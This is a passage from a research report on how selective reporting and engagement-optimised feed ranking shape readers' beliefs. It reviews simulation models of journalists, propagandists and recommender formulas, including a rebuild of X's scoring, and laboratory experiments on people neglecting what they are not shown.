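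They tested three reporting practices. Under hyperbole, the journalist multiplies the size of each event by a fixed number. Under extremity bias, the journalist reports events accurately but leaves out those within a certain distance of normal. Under fair reporting, the journalist pairs each event on one side of normal with an event on the other side, however rare events on that other side are.

When journalists reported everything, the agents learned the truth. Otherwise they learned the average and spread of the reports, or something close to them. The table gives an example in which the true average is one unit above what society regards as normal. Its figures follow from the model's definitions, but the paper does not report them. Variance measures how widely the values are spread.

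| Reporting practice | Average of the reports | Variance of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Double the size of every event | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Report only events more than one unit from normal | 1.66 | 0.77 |
| Report equal numbers from each side of normal | 0.38 | 1.24 |

Extremity bias removes nearly all mild seasons from the reports in this example, because few are mild enough to pass the threshold. Readers therefore conclude that seasons are almost always severe. Fair reporting, by contrast, makes a world of severe seasons look nearly normal. It still improved beliefs on average across the simulations, but only because it partly offset the other two practices, which both push reports away from normal.

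All three practices did more damage when society's idea of normal was wrong. This can create a vicious circle in which mistaken public beliefs determine what journalists treat as surprising or balanced, and the resulting reports keep those beliefs mistaken. Mohseni and colleagues did not simulate the whole circle, because their model keeps the value that counts as normal fixed.

Mohseni and colleagues then added confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs and dismiss evidence that does not. At the strongest setting, an agent accepts about 32% of reports that lie one unit from its current estimate and only 5% of those two units away. Extremity bias now produces polarisation. The reports form two clusters with a gap between them, and agents drift towards the nearer one. Two agents who start with identical beliefs can also end up far apart because they see the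 same kinds of report in a different order. They give the example of someone who first hears about several serious cases of a disease and then starts to discount the mild ones. This person sees no reports of moderate cases, which might have brought their estimate back.

Fair reporting also stops helping, because it guarantees reports on both sides and each agent can settle on one cluster and ignore the other. The combination of extremity bias, fair reporting and confirmation bias misled agents most. Hyperbole, the only practice that involves falsehood, did not polarise them in this way, because exaggeration spreads the reports out without leaving a gap in the middle.

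These agents always assume that events follow a bell curve and never notice that the reports don't, whereas real readers often become less certain when they see contradictory reports. The model also leaves out the most partisan outlets, which report only one side. Fair reporting would probably help in those cases.

### A propagandist who shares only real results

Tobacco companies used selection deliberately. In 1954 their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies, some by independent scientists. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled the strategy to see whether it could work on people who reason well.

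Scientists in the model compare two treatments. The old one succeeds half the time, and the new one is slightly better, though nobody knows this at first. In each round, every scientist gives a number of patients the treatment he or she believes is better and shares the results with colleagues. Policy makers, who run no tests, begin sceptical of the new treatment. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who searches all the scientists' results and passes on only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

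Under many settings, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Nobody had falsified or suppressed a result. The policy makers updated by Bayes' rule on everything they received, but did not allow for how the propagandist chose which results to share.

The strategy depends on misleading results that occur by chance. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of studies will show success in fewer than half their patients. With 20 scientists testing it, the propagandist has around five such results to share in every round. The proportion drops to 13% with 100 patients per study and to below one in a thousand with 1,000. The propagandist also has fewer misleading results to share when the difference between the treatments is larger. Policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more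 scientists. If they kept listening to the same number, adding scientists generally did not help and often made their beliefs worse, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from.

Part of the effect came from repetition, because policy makers could receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained.

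In a second version, the propagandist runs honest studies, publishes only the favourable ones, and does best by making every study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures, about 450 of them if the treatment works 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly have shown that the treatment worked. In a feed, a post about one person's experience is in effect a study with one patient. Even when the overall evidence is clear, many true individual cases will point the other way, so a feed of personal stories leaves far more room for misleading selection than a feed of research summaries.

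Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a well-intentioned journalist who shares one result for each side each round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, because results that favoured the better treatment were stronger on average. But they learned no faster than they would have from two results picked at random, and often much more slowly.

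### Does the theory apply to ranked feeds?

One model describes journalists and the other describes propagandists and a journalist, but neither includes a recommender. Mohseni and colleagues say their model could readily extend to social media algorithms, and they argue that the mix of accurate content users see deserves more attention in the debate.

The models' account of how a selected sample leads to a mistaken belief also applies to recommender algorithms, because the agents respond only to the reports they receive, whether an editor, a lobbyist or software chose them. Their account of how the sample is selected does not apply to engagement-optimised ranking. The propagandist favours one conclusion by definition, whereas the ranking favours one side only if posts on that side draw more of the reactions it is optimised for. The models also leave out personalisation and the effect of users'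 reactions on later rankings.

The models also leave out what users do before ranking starts. *Addressing the dangers of misrepresenting scientific evidence online*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a study of 5 million tweets about masks. The study found that people who post about science amplified some studies and disparaged others, creating rival bodies of evidence. A ranking algorithm that added no bias of its own would still pass these selective collections on to readers.

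The argument therefore fails if engagement is unrelated to which side the evidence supports, because ranking alone then gives r = 1. Readers might still see too many extreme cases, but neither side would gain. Whether engagement favours some kinds of claim depends partly on how people react to them, which simulations of ranking have explored.

The scores in X's formula do not determine r by themselves. In the earlier example, the alarming post scored about twice as high as the research summary under the August 2026 weights, but that doesn't make r about 2. A user who reads 35 posts sees the one ranked 35th and misses the one ranked 36th, however close their scores. So r could be very large if every alarming post scored slightly higher than every calm one, while the same average difference would have little effect on r if scores varied widely within each group.

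Selection could also favour good evidence. Mohseni and colleagues point out that textbook writers choose clear studies that support the best current view and leave out confusing ones. This selection is unrepresentative but usually leads students to accurate beliefs. A feed that favoured large trials over small ones might also lead readers to accurate beliefs, and a reader who adjusted for the selection would then end up with less accurate ones. The formula treats all findings as equally informative, so it applies best when the feed's selection depends little on their quality.

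The argument also fails if readers correct well enough for how the sample was selected. According to Brundage and colleagues, many people in laboratory experiments do not, even when they could work out the selection process. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, tested the argument more directly and found that engagement ranking on a miniature platform tended to make beliefs less accurate, though effects varied by topic.

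Finally, the feed may be only a small part of what people learn from. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Dan Williams argues that Americans' difficulty in agreeing on basic facts has deeper causes than social media. Other sources can greatly change the result of the calculation. Suppose the reader who ignores selection had first seen a random sample of 30 findings, perhaps in a good review article, and 12 of them pointed to harm. The same 15 items from the feed would then leave this reader at 40% instead of 88%. With a random sample of only 15, the reader would still have ended up at 69%.

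## Models and simulations of engagement ranking

So far the selection ratio has been an assumed number. Researchers use models of engagement ranking to try to explain where a tilt could come from. They work out what happens when people with particular habits react to posts and a platform uses those reactions to rank posts.

### Why extreme users count for more

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a platform where people look for information on a question with a numerical answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a private estimate of the answer, and each news item also contains an estimate. The estimates are unbiased but imprecise, and they form a bell curve around the true answer. Before clicking, users can see only which side of a neutral point an item's estimate falls on. Most prefer items from their own side, and users are more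 likely to click on higher-ranked items.

After reading an item, a user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. Only some users highlight at all, and they highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own estimate. A user is more likely to highlight the further their estimate is from the neutral point, which in the main version is also the truth. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance is zero at the neutral point, 39% one standard deviation away and 86% at two. Very extreme users are rare, so the number of people who highlight peaks about 1.2 standard deviations to either side of the truth.

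A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η (eta), a weight that the platform chooses. The platform ranks items by popularity, the next user sees the new order, and that user's reactions change it again. Before this loop has had any effect, an item's expected popularity is proportional to

1 + η × (highlights per click)

Suppose 2% of clicks on a moderate item lead to a highlight, compared with 10% for an extreme item. With η = 0, the two are equally popular. With η = 10, the moderate item's popularity is 1.2 and the extreme item's is 2.0. With η = 100, they are 3 and 11. The extreme item moves up the ranking and more people click on it, including moderates who never highlight anything, so a fairly small group of users shapes what everyone else reads.

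Germano and colleagues prove that raising η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation, assuming that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity. They checked this assumption by simulation. When they raised η from 0 to 100, the average distance between the truth and what people read grew from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale, and the gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8.

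They call the distance from the truth "misinformation", but no item in the model is fabricated. The result is closer to what this report calls an unrepresentative sample, because honest estimates near the truth rank low when few people share them. Mohseni and colleagues had to assume a journalist who leaves out moderate events, whereas here the same gap in the middle appears without anyone intending it. The ranking favours extremes on both sides equally, so it gives neither side an overall advantage. Individual readers can still see a lopsided sample because most of them click mainly on items from their own side.

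The result depends on extreme users highlighting more than others. If everyone were equally likely to highlight, most highlights would come from the many users near the truth, and the same increase in η would reduce the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7 and the gap between the sides from 1.8 to 1.3. The assumption has some support for politics. Bakshy and colleagues studied more than 10 million US Facebook users in 2015 and found that shares of political and other serious news clustered towards the ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. The model therefore predicts worse outcomes for political news but possibly better ones for restaurant reviews. Outcomes for health information could improve or worsen. Germano and colleagues suggest that sharing helped to spread accurate practical advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before the subject became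 partisan.

The result can also reverse when the neutral point is far from the truth. People with accurate estimates then count as extreme and highlight more, so a higher η can bring readers closer to the truth.

In an extension, the platform gives each side its own ranking, based more on reactions from that side. This raises engagement and polarisation but has almost no effect on misinformation. Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each highlight, which would give them a reason to choose a lower η. The model covers what people click on but not how their beliefs change.

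### A comparison with surveys

Germano and colleagues interpret Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 as a rise in η. To test the prediction about polarisation, they compared changes in political views among people more exposed to Facebook with changes among others over the same period. The table gives the results from their strictest specifications.

| | Italy | United States |
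|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Ipsos, June 2017 to June 2018 | Pew Research Center, 2016 to 2019 |
| Respondents | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| More exposed group | People who use the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who do not | Users of other social media |
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Extra rise in the more exposed group | 4.6 percentage points | 7.2 percentage points |

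The two countries' figures are not directly comparable. Italians counted as non-moderate if they placed themselves on the "left" or "right" rather than the centre-left or centre-right, while Americans had to call themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative". Affective polarisation could be measured only from the Italian surveys. It rose by an extra 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The paper's text gives 0.9, which its table does not support.

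The Italian surveys did not record Facebook use, so internet use served as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, close to when the effect on extremism first appeared. Leaving out January to March gives a similar estimate of 5.0 points, but a campaign conducted partly online could affect internet users' politics for longer than that.

The American comparison identifies Facebook users directly but uses only six surveys over three and a half years. One simpler specification gives an estimate of 4.4 points, which is too imprecise to rule out chance. Before the change, Facebook users were about 5 points less likely to hold non-moderate views than similar users of other platforms, so roughly two thirds of the rise closed that gap.

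Neither country's data cover misinformation or what people saw in their feeds. The surveys therefore fit the prediction about polarisation but cannot confirm the mechanism. Facebook also changed several things at once. It favoured posts from friends and family, and it gave the most points to substantial comments. Such comments can be hostile, whereas a highlight in the model always signals agreement.

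### A well-meaning platform that misreads its users

Germano and colleagues assume a platform that wants engagement for its own sake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but has to judge their happiness from their behaviour. They compare this platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest would rather have had the bowl taken away.

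Each user in the model has two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2". Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
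- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user still cannot leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. So

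expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Users can foresee all this through System 2, so a user who expects a negative net benefit doesn't open the app. The table shows the effect of making content more moreish, using invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items viewed | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
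| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length (the middle column) will keep raising p, because it treats longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction. Engagement peaks at exactly the value of p where the user gains nothing from the visit. Slightly above that value, the most engaged user stops visiting altogether, which the platform would not predict from session length.

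More engagement doesn't always mean less welfare, however. If moreishness were zero, a longer session would mean that system 2 wanted to stay longer. Content can also become more moreish and more valuable together. With q fixed, a rise in moreishness lowers welfare when

(rise in v) × (items wanted) < W × (rise in unwanted items)

If v in the example rose by 0.4 times p, a moreishness of 0.5 would give the user a net benefit of 6, compared with 5 at zero. The benefit would peak there and then fall while sessions kept getting longer, until the user quit at just under 0.9. The platform cannot tell from session length whether it has passed the peak, so it needs other information, such as YouTube's surveys asking whether people were glad to have watched a video.

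The model does not account for whether content is true. System 2 may enjoy an article that misleads it, and a dull but representative account of the evidence may have little value to either system. In this model, ranking for session length would distort factual content only if misleading items were more moreish than others, which Kleinberg and colleagues neither assume nor test. They also keep the mix of items constant during a session, so the model describes what content a platform supplies, not the order of posts in a feed.

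### X's 2023 formula, rebuilt

Li and Gao rebuilt the scoring stage of the recommender that Twitter published in 2023 and applied it to posts about the 2024 US election. Of 40.3 million posts, they labelled those that linked to sites on a list of unreliable sources as low-credibility and those that linked to mainstream news outlets as high-credibility. Only 2.2% of the posts received a label. They trained a model to predict each post's replies, reposts, likes and quotes (reposts with an added comment), then combined the predictions into a score, using the published weights for the first three and an assumed weight for quotes. In the simulation, a post's score determines how many people see it.

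Li and Gao argue that the problem lies in adding the predictions together. A weighted sum lets any reaction make up for a lack of any other at a fixed rate, such as 27 likes for one reply under the 2023 weights. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones because these require writing something. A post can therefore score well on quick reactions alone.

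This would help unreliable sources if they depended more on quick reactions, and in these data they did. The reply shares given earlier, 33.0% for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for high-credibility ones, come from the same data and exclude likes. With total engagement held equal, low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Both received about eight likes.

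Low-credibility posts in this collection received, on average, about a third as many views as high-credibility posts, although the paper's title is a question about why misinformation spreads faster. Li and Gao use "narrows the gap" to mean that a rule reduces the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to the others, even though those posts already had less. They claim that a formula that required thoughtful reactions would give unreliable sources even less exposure.

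Under the proposed remedy, the platform would compute the usual score, then multiply it by a number between 0 and 1 that falls sharply when the weighted predictions for replies and quotes drop below a threshold. At the main setting, with total exposure held constant, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by 5% of its previous value. At twice that threshold, it fell by 8%. The top tenth of posts stayed the same because the threshold mostly rearranged the middle of the ranking. Expected engagement per view rose, although this estimate comes from the same model that produced the scores.

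Changing the weights had much less effect than the threshold. Li and Gao tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among the four reactions, and 74.3% of them gave low-credibility posts a relative advantage compared with the published weights. Only 1.0% had at least half the threshold's effect. Ignoring likes and reposts produced 6.9% of that effect. The most effective set of weights produced 74.6%, but it ranked posts by predicted quotes alone. X's own cut in the reply weight to 5.0 made no detectable difference.

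Requiring thoughtful reactions worked against low-credibility posts in all 46 robustness checks, which varied factors such as the prediction model, the week of data and the division between quick and thoughtful reactions. Most of these checks, however, tested a related rule instead of the threshold, in which quick reactions only multiply the credit a post has earned from thoughtful ones. Li and Gao varied the threshold's level and steepness separately, and the result kept its direction at all 12 settings. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular setting. But the checks share the same simulation design, collection of posts and way of judging credibility, so they cannot reveal a fault in any of these. The checks that varied the number of simulated users from 25,000 to 100,000 could not have failed, because the simulation calculates each post's spread without using that number.

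### Is the fault in engagement or in the formula?

Li and Gao present their result as a correction to Kleinberg and colleagues. They say the earlier model treats a bias towards impulse as inherent in any engagement ranking. They trace the bias instead to one layer of the recommender, which a platform could replace while still ranking by engagement.

The two positions are less opposed than this suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that engagement is a good guide for some kinds of content, but they object that a platform can't tell from behaviour alone which kind it is dealing with. To avoid this problem, the threshold relies on the assumption that replies and quotes come from considered judgement. This is doubtful, since an angry reply can be as impulsive as a like. The audits discussed later give evidence about what replies express. The papers also measure different harms. A formula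 could reduce the reach of unreliable websites and still keep people scrolling for longer than they want.

Li and Gao's finding that changing weights hardly helps does not necessarily contradict Germano and colleagues, who blame a weight and recommend shifting weight from likes and shares to clicks. Li and Gao searched through 2,083 sets of weights, but the rebuilt formula has no term for clicks, so they never tested that remedy.

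The theories make different predictions about Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to both reshares and comments. Germano and colleagues treat both as highlights, so their model predicts harm from both. Li and Gao's argument implies that the extra weight on reshares would help unreliable sources, but that the extra weight on comments might not. Surveys taken before and after the change cannot separate the two effects because both weights changed together, but an experiment that randomly assigned users to different ranking formulas could.

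### What the simulations cannot establish

Li and Gao checked that their simulation reproduced how replies and total engagement were distributed across real posts. This is a reasonable test of how well it describes the old formula, but not of what would happen under a new one. The simulated users never change their habits and the prediction model never retrains. On a real platform both would adapt, and people who post for attention would learn to provoke replies. The rebuilt recommender also gives each post the same score for every user, whereas X's score depends on who is looking.

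A more basic limit is that the labels are ratings of websites, so a false claim with no link gets no label, and a misleading article in a respected newspaper counts as high-credibility. Li and Gao tested how much this matters by having a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts. The threshold pushed misleading posts down slightly less than others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X's users. In nearly all of these notes, users rated the post as misleading. Adding a text classifier for misleading claims helped, but Li and Gao present this only as a proof of concept.

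Even perfect labels for truth would not identify accurate posts that are unrepresentative. If the patient's ten posts about a medicine had each linked to a newspaper's accurate report of someone it harmed, all ten would count as high-credibility. None of the three papers estimates a selection ratio for a contested question, which would require sorting posts by the side they support and comparing the result with a count of the evidence.

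The threshold could even make this kind of selection worse. In the earlier worked example, the alarming case outscored the research summary by 3.3 to one under the 2023 weights because it was more likely to draw replies. Applying the threshold at its main setting would increase the lead to 5.8 to one. The exact figure depends on the invented probabilities, but the threshold always penalises the post with fewer predicted replies more heavily.

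## Laboratory experiments: do people allow for what they are not shown?

A feed that puts an alarming case above a research summary misleads only readers who don't allow for what it left out. It is hard to check whether readers make this allowance on a real platform, because neither they nor researchers know the exact selection ratio. In a laboratory, researchers can set the selection rule, tell participants what it is, and compare their answers with the correct one.

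### An average with numbers missing

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added enough numbers from the other side to make three. Participants then estimated the average, and closer estimates earned more money. Participants knew all these rules and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting.

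Participants can allow for the hidden numbers without much arithmetic. After a first guess of "above 100", any hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate for each is 70 (or 130 after a guess of "below"). Full correction means including these estimates in the average, while full neglect means averaging only the numbers on the screen.

In one task, participants first saw 150, and most guessed "above". The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110, and hid 50 and 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting the two hidden numbers as 70 gives

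(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

which is also the true average. The 74 participants who did this task gave a mean estimate of 119.4. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and gave a mean estimate of 109.8. Both groups had the same information, so the difference comes from whether the low numbers appeared on the screen.

Enke scored each estimate from 0 for full correction to 1 for full neglect, so an estimate of 120 in this task scores 0.5. Over eight tasks, people who saw selected numbers averaged 0.49. Because of their errors, they could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

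Many participants either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely, which the average score does not show. Enke classified 224 participants from this experiment and two variants of it by the rule that best fitted their answers, and about 60% were closest to one of these extremes. Of the 150 who did not correct more or less fully, 51 gave almost exactly the answers expected from ignoring the hidden numbers. Only 53% of participants used one method consistently, but 87% of those either corrected fully or neglected fully. The inconsistent participants' errors did not cancel out, and their average score was 0.35. Brundage and colleagues write that roughly half the participants essentially reported the uncorrected average. That fraction is close to the average score but overstates how many people neglected the hidden numbers completely.

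In one variant, participants first did six similar tasks and learned the true average after each one, but afterwards they showed as much neglect as people without this feedback.

### Forgetting the missing numbers or failing to correct for them

People could make this mistake because they can't work out the correction, or because they never think of the hidden numbers. Enke's further experiments suggest that the second reason explains much of the error. Almost 80% of participants answered correctly when asked directly for the expected average of numbers that were all above 100, or all below it.

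Enke then removed the selection problem by showing participants four of eight numbers, chosen at random. They should have counted each of the four unseen numbers as 100, but many still averaged only the numbers they saw. The distribution of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from that in the main experiment. The selection was unbiased, so their mistake can't have come from misunderstanding selection bias.

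Harder arithmetic made neglect worse, even when the correction stayed the same. In a simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In a complex version, the low numbers were still all 70, but the high ones were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In both versions, after a guess of "above", anyone who remembered the hidden numbers knew that each was a 70. The average neglect score was 0.13 in the simple version and between 0.2 and 0.3 higher in the complex one, even though participants spent longer on the complex tasks. Using two numbers instead of six also reduced neglect. Enke interprets this to mean that people busy with the numbers in front of them have less attention left for the ones they can't see.

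Neglect fell when Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen, telling participants to also pay attention to the numbers they were not shown. The average score fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. The hint contained no new information, so it must have worked by bringing the hidden numbers to mind. Some neglect remained, which suggests that some people also had trouble with the logic.

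### When nobody states the rule

Enke's participants knew much more about the selection rule they faced than users of a feed do. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much participants knew about the rule. Each of 186 students in Valencia had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, returning each to the urn before drawing the next. It showed every red ball but only one in ten of the blue ones, on average. Students then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and said how confident they were. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned €10.

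The selection ratio in favour of red is 10, so the selection formula predicts that red balls will make up 53% of those shown from an urn with 10 red balls, 87% from one with 40, and 94% from one with 60. A student who ignores the selection will therefore tend to guess 60 whatever the urn contains.

One group knew the exact rule. A second knew that the computer drew five balls each round and showed only some of them, but not how it chose. The third was told only that the number of balls shown would vary.

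| | Exact rule stated | Warned that some draws were hidden | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of guesses that were 60 (a third would be right on average) | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Average guess in the last round (the expected number is 37) | 36.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Students who won the €10 | 55% | 47% | 39% |

The group that knew the rule showed no overall bias, though many individual guesses were wrong. The other groups overestimated the number of red balls, and their bias grew over the ten rounds. The general warning did not significantly change the guesses. Students who had taken more statistics courses did no better. When students didn't know how the computer selected the balls, the more reflective ones, as measured by a short test of trick questions, followed the "what you see is all there is" rule more closely because they made fewer random mistakes in applying it.

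Confidence rose over the rounds and was about the same in all three groups. The two groups without the rule often saw samples that were almost entirely red, although they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. This should have made them suspicious, but they became no more cautious. The uncorrected reader in the earlier calculation also grew more certain, but probably for a different reason. Within the two groups, students who had seen more balls were no more confident, so López-Pérez and colleagues think that confidence grew more with practice at the task than with the amount of data. The students earned nothing for judging their own accuracy well.

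Some of this behaviour could be rational. A student who wonders whether the computer is hiding balls may see none in several rounds, which is consistent with the computer simply showing a varying number. López-Pérez and colleagues calculate that a careful reasoner with few red balls in the urn could wrongly become convinced that there was no selection. But a careful reasoner with 60 red balls would usually discover the selection, and the students with 60 were no better at discovering it than the others.

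Enke's participants also knew the rule, yet many neglected it. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that their task was easier. Students who knew the rule saw every red ball and knew the total number of draws, so they only had to divide one by the other. Users of a feed have no such total. They don't see, for example, how many people took a medicine without incident. This group's good performance is therefore weak evidence of how well people would correct for a feed's selection, even if its ranking formula were public.

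### Counting the same report twice

Reposts create a related problem. Suppose one account reports a figure of 130. Three other accounts each find a new figure of 90, average it with the 130 they have read, and post 110. A reader who averages the four posts gets 115, although the four original figures average 100. The reader could recover the three new figures, but only by noticing that each of the later posts already includes the first figure.

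In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people treat such overlapping reports as independent, so their beliefs swing too far when a story is repeated. The paper's appendix gives neglect scores for groups of 46 to 48 people, again with 0 for correct and 1 for complete neglect. The median was 0.68 when reports overlapped and 0.05 when they didn't. Raising the stakes, which roughly doubled participants' earnings, hardly changed the result (0.65). In a simpler version of the task, the median for overlapping reports fell to 0.00.

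Most participants had the computational skills to solve the problem but approached it wrongly once it became moderately complex. Directing their attention to the overlap and the original reports had a large effect. Enke and Zimmermann also ran an experimental asset market, which they reported in an early version of the paper. The same mistake made individuals too optimistic or pessimistic and affected the market as a whole, and trading with others did not eliminate it.

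Ten plain reposts of one post probably resemble the simple task, because each shows the original author's name. A dozen accounts describing one study in their own words, perhaps mixed with cases of their own, are closer to the complex task. The experiments suggest that people would allow for the repetition fairly well in the reposts but badly in the paraphrases, though Enke and Zimmermann did not test either.

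### Political mistakes without a political motive

Brundage and colleagues argue that selection neglect could explain many false beliefs about politics. US state legislators, for example, tend to think their constituents are more conservative than they are. The error is largest on gun control, where lobbying is intense and the people who contact politicians are especially unrepresentative. Partisans also believe that the number of people on the other side with extreme views is almost twice the true number, which is consistent with selection neglect because people with extreme views post more about politics.

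Motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true, is a familiar alternative explanation. Someone who dislikes the other party may enjoy thinking it is full of extremists. But selection neglect would lead even a person with no stake in the answer to make the same mistake after seeing the same posts. Enke's participants had no reason to want an average of 130. They might have wanted their first guess to look right, but the control group made the same kind of guess and estimated the average accurately.

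Outside the laboratory, the two explanations often predict the same belief, as they do for partisans. Beliefs about income help to separate them. People on low incomes tend to overestimate their position in the national income distribution, while people on high incomes tend to underestimate theirs. A wish to feel well off might explain the first error but hardly the second. People would make both errors if they judged the country by neighbours who earn about as much as they do.

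Brundage and colleagues suggest several tests:

- Researchers could measure selection neglect with neutral problems like Enke's and see whether the people who show more of it also hold more mistaken political beliefs.
- They could run experiments with political content in which participants know how the sample was selected. A participant who knows the rule has a correct answer to reach, so any remaining error can't come from reasonable uncertainty about the bias.
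- They could tell people the true figures for the whole population. This should reduce errors whatever their cause, but it may work better on errors that come from a poor sample than on beliefs tied to someone's ideology or identity.
- They could draw attention to what is missing, as Enke did. If that corrects a political belief, the belief probably owed something to neglect.

Most studies check only the direction in which a biased source changes beliefs. Measuring the size of the change would also help, because people who ignore the bias should respond more than people who suspect it but don't know how large it is. Brundage and colleagues concede that few if any studies of real political beliefs have tested selection neglect directly. There is strong evidence that people make this mistake in laboratories, but only circumstantial evidence so far that it produces their political beliefs.

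### Three-post feeds, ranked five ways

Experiments with numbers and coloured balls are very different from using a feed. An experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* came closer, and is one of the few to measure whether ranking made beliefs more accurate. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) gives the details, and the abstract of the version published in April 2026 describes the same main findings.

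Burton and colleagues first had 497 US residents vote on 72 short posts, paraphrased from real ones on sites such as X and Reddit. The posts covered six topics, with six posts on each side of each topic. People could vote a post up, vote it down or pass. They upvoted 57% of posts that agreed with them and 24% of posts that didn't, and were more likely to vote on hostile posts than on civil ones.

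Another 995 people, half of them liberal, then rated their views on the same topics from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic, and rated their views again. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts: whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of that month, and whether the S&P 500 share index would close the month below its level six months earlier. Only the forecast of a record hot July turned out to be true.

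The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings, which chose the three posts out of twelve.

| Ranking | Posts it chose |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up and down combined |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
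| "Intelligence" | Those with the most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side |

The "intelligence" ranking selects for points that the other side values and the reader's own side tends to pass over. It does not assess whether a post is true.

To compare the rankings, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition. They measured how much closer to the truth each group's average forecast had moved, and how much the average person's forecast had improved. The table shows how often a group with the "intelligence" ranking did better than a group with another ranking, averaged over the three forecasts. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

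| "Intelligence" ranking compared with | Group's average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement, not personalised | 17% | 25% |

The experiment measured agreement on the three opinion topics by how widely views were spread across a whole group, not by the gap between liberals and conservatives. Bridging increased agreement more than personalised engagement did in 65% of comparisons. But it did worse than the other three rankings, and beat random selection in only 35% of comparisons. Platforms have also tried bridging on real users, in field experiments described later.

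Ranking by personalised engagement did worse than every other ranking method on accuracy and agreement, although its readers found the posts the most insightful. This adds to the earlier doubt about satisfaction surveys, since readers may well find a post insightful because it supports what they already think.

The results do not show that engagement ranking is harmful in general. In the 2024 results, readers were more accurate with the "intelligence" ranking than with personalised engagement ranking, but they were most accurate of the three with ranking by total votes, even though they found its posts the least civil and the most emotional. The University of Copenhagen's summary quotes Burton as saying that the "intelligence" ranking improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but for engagement this holds only for the personalised version. The personalised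 ranking differed from ranking by total votes by counting only upvotes, and only those from the reader's own side. Either difference could have caused the lower accuracy.

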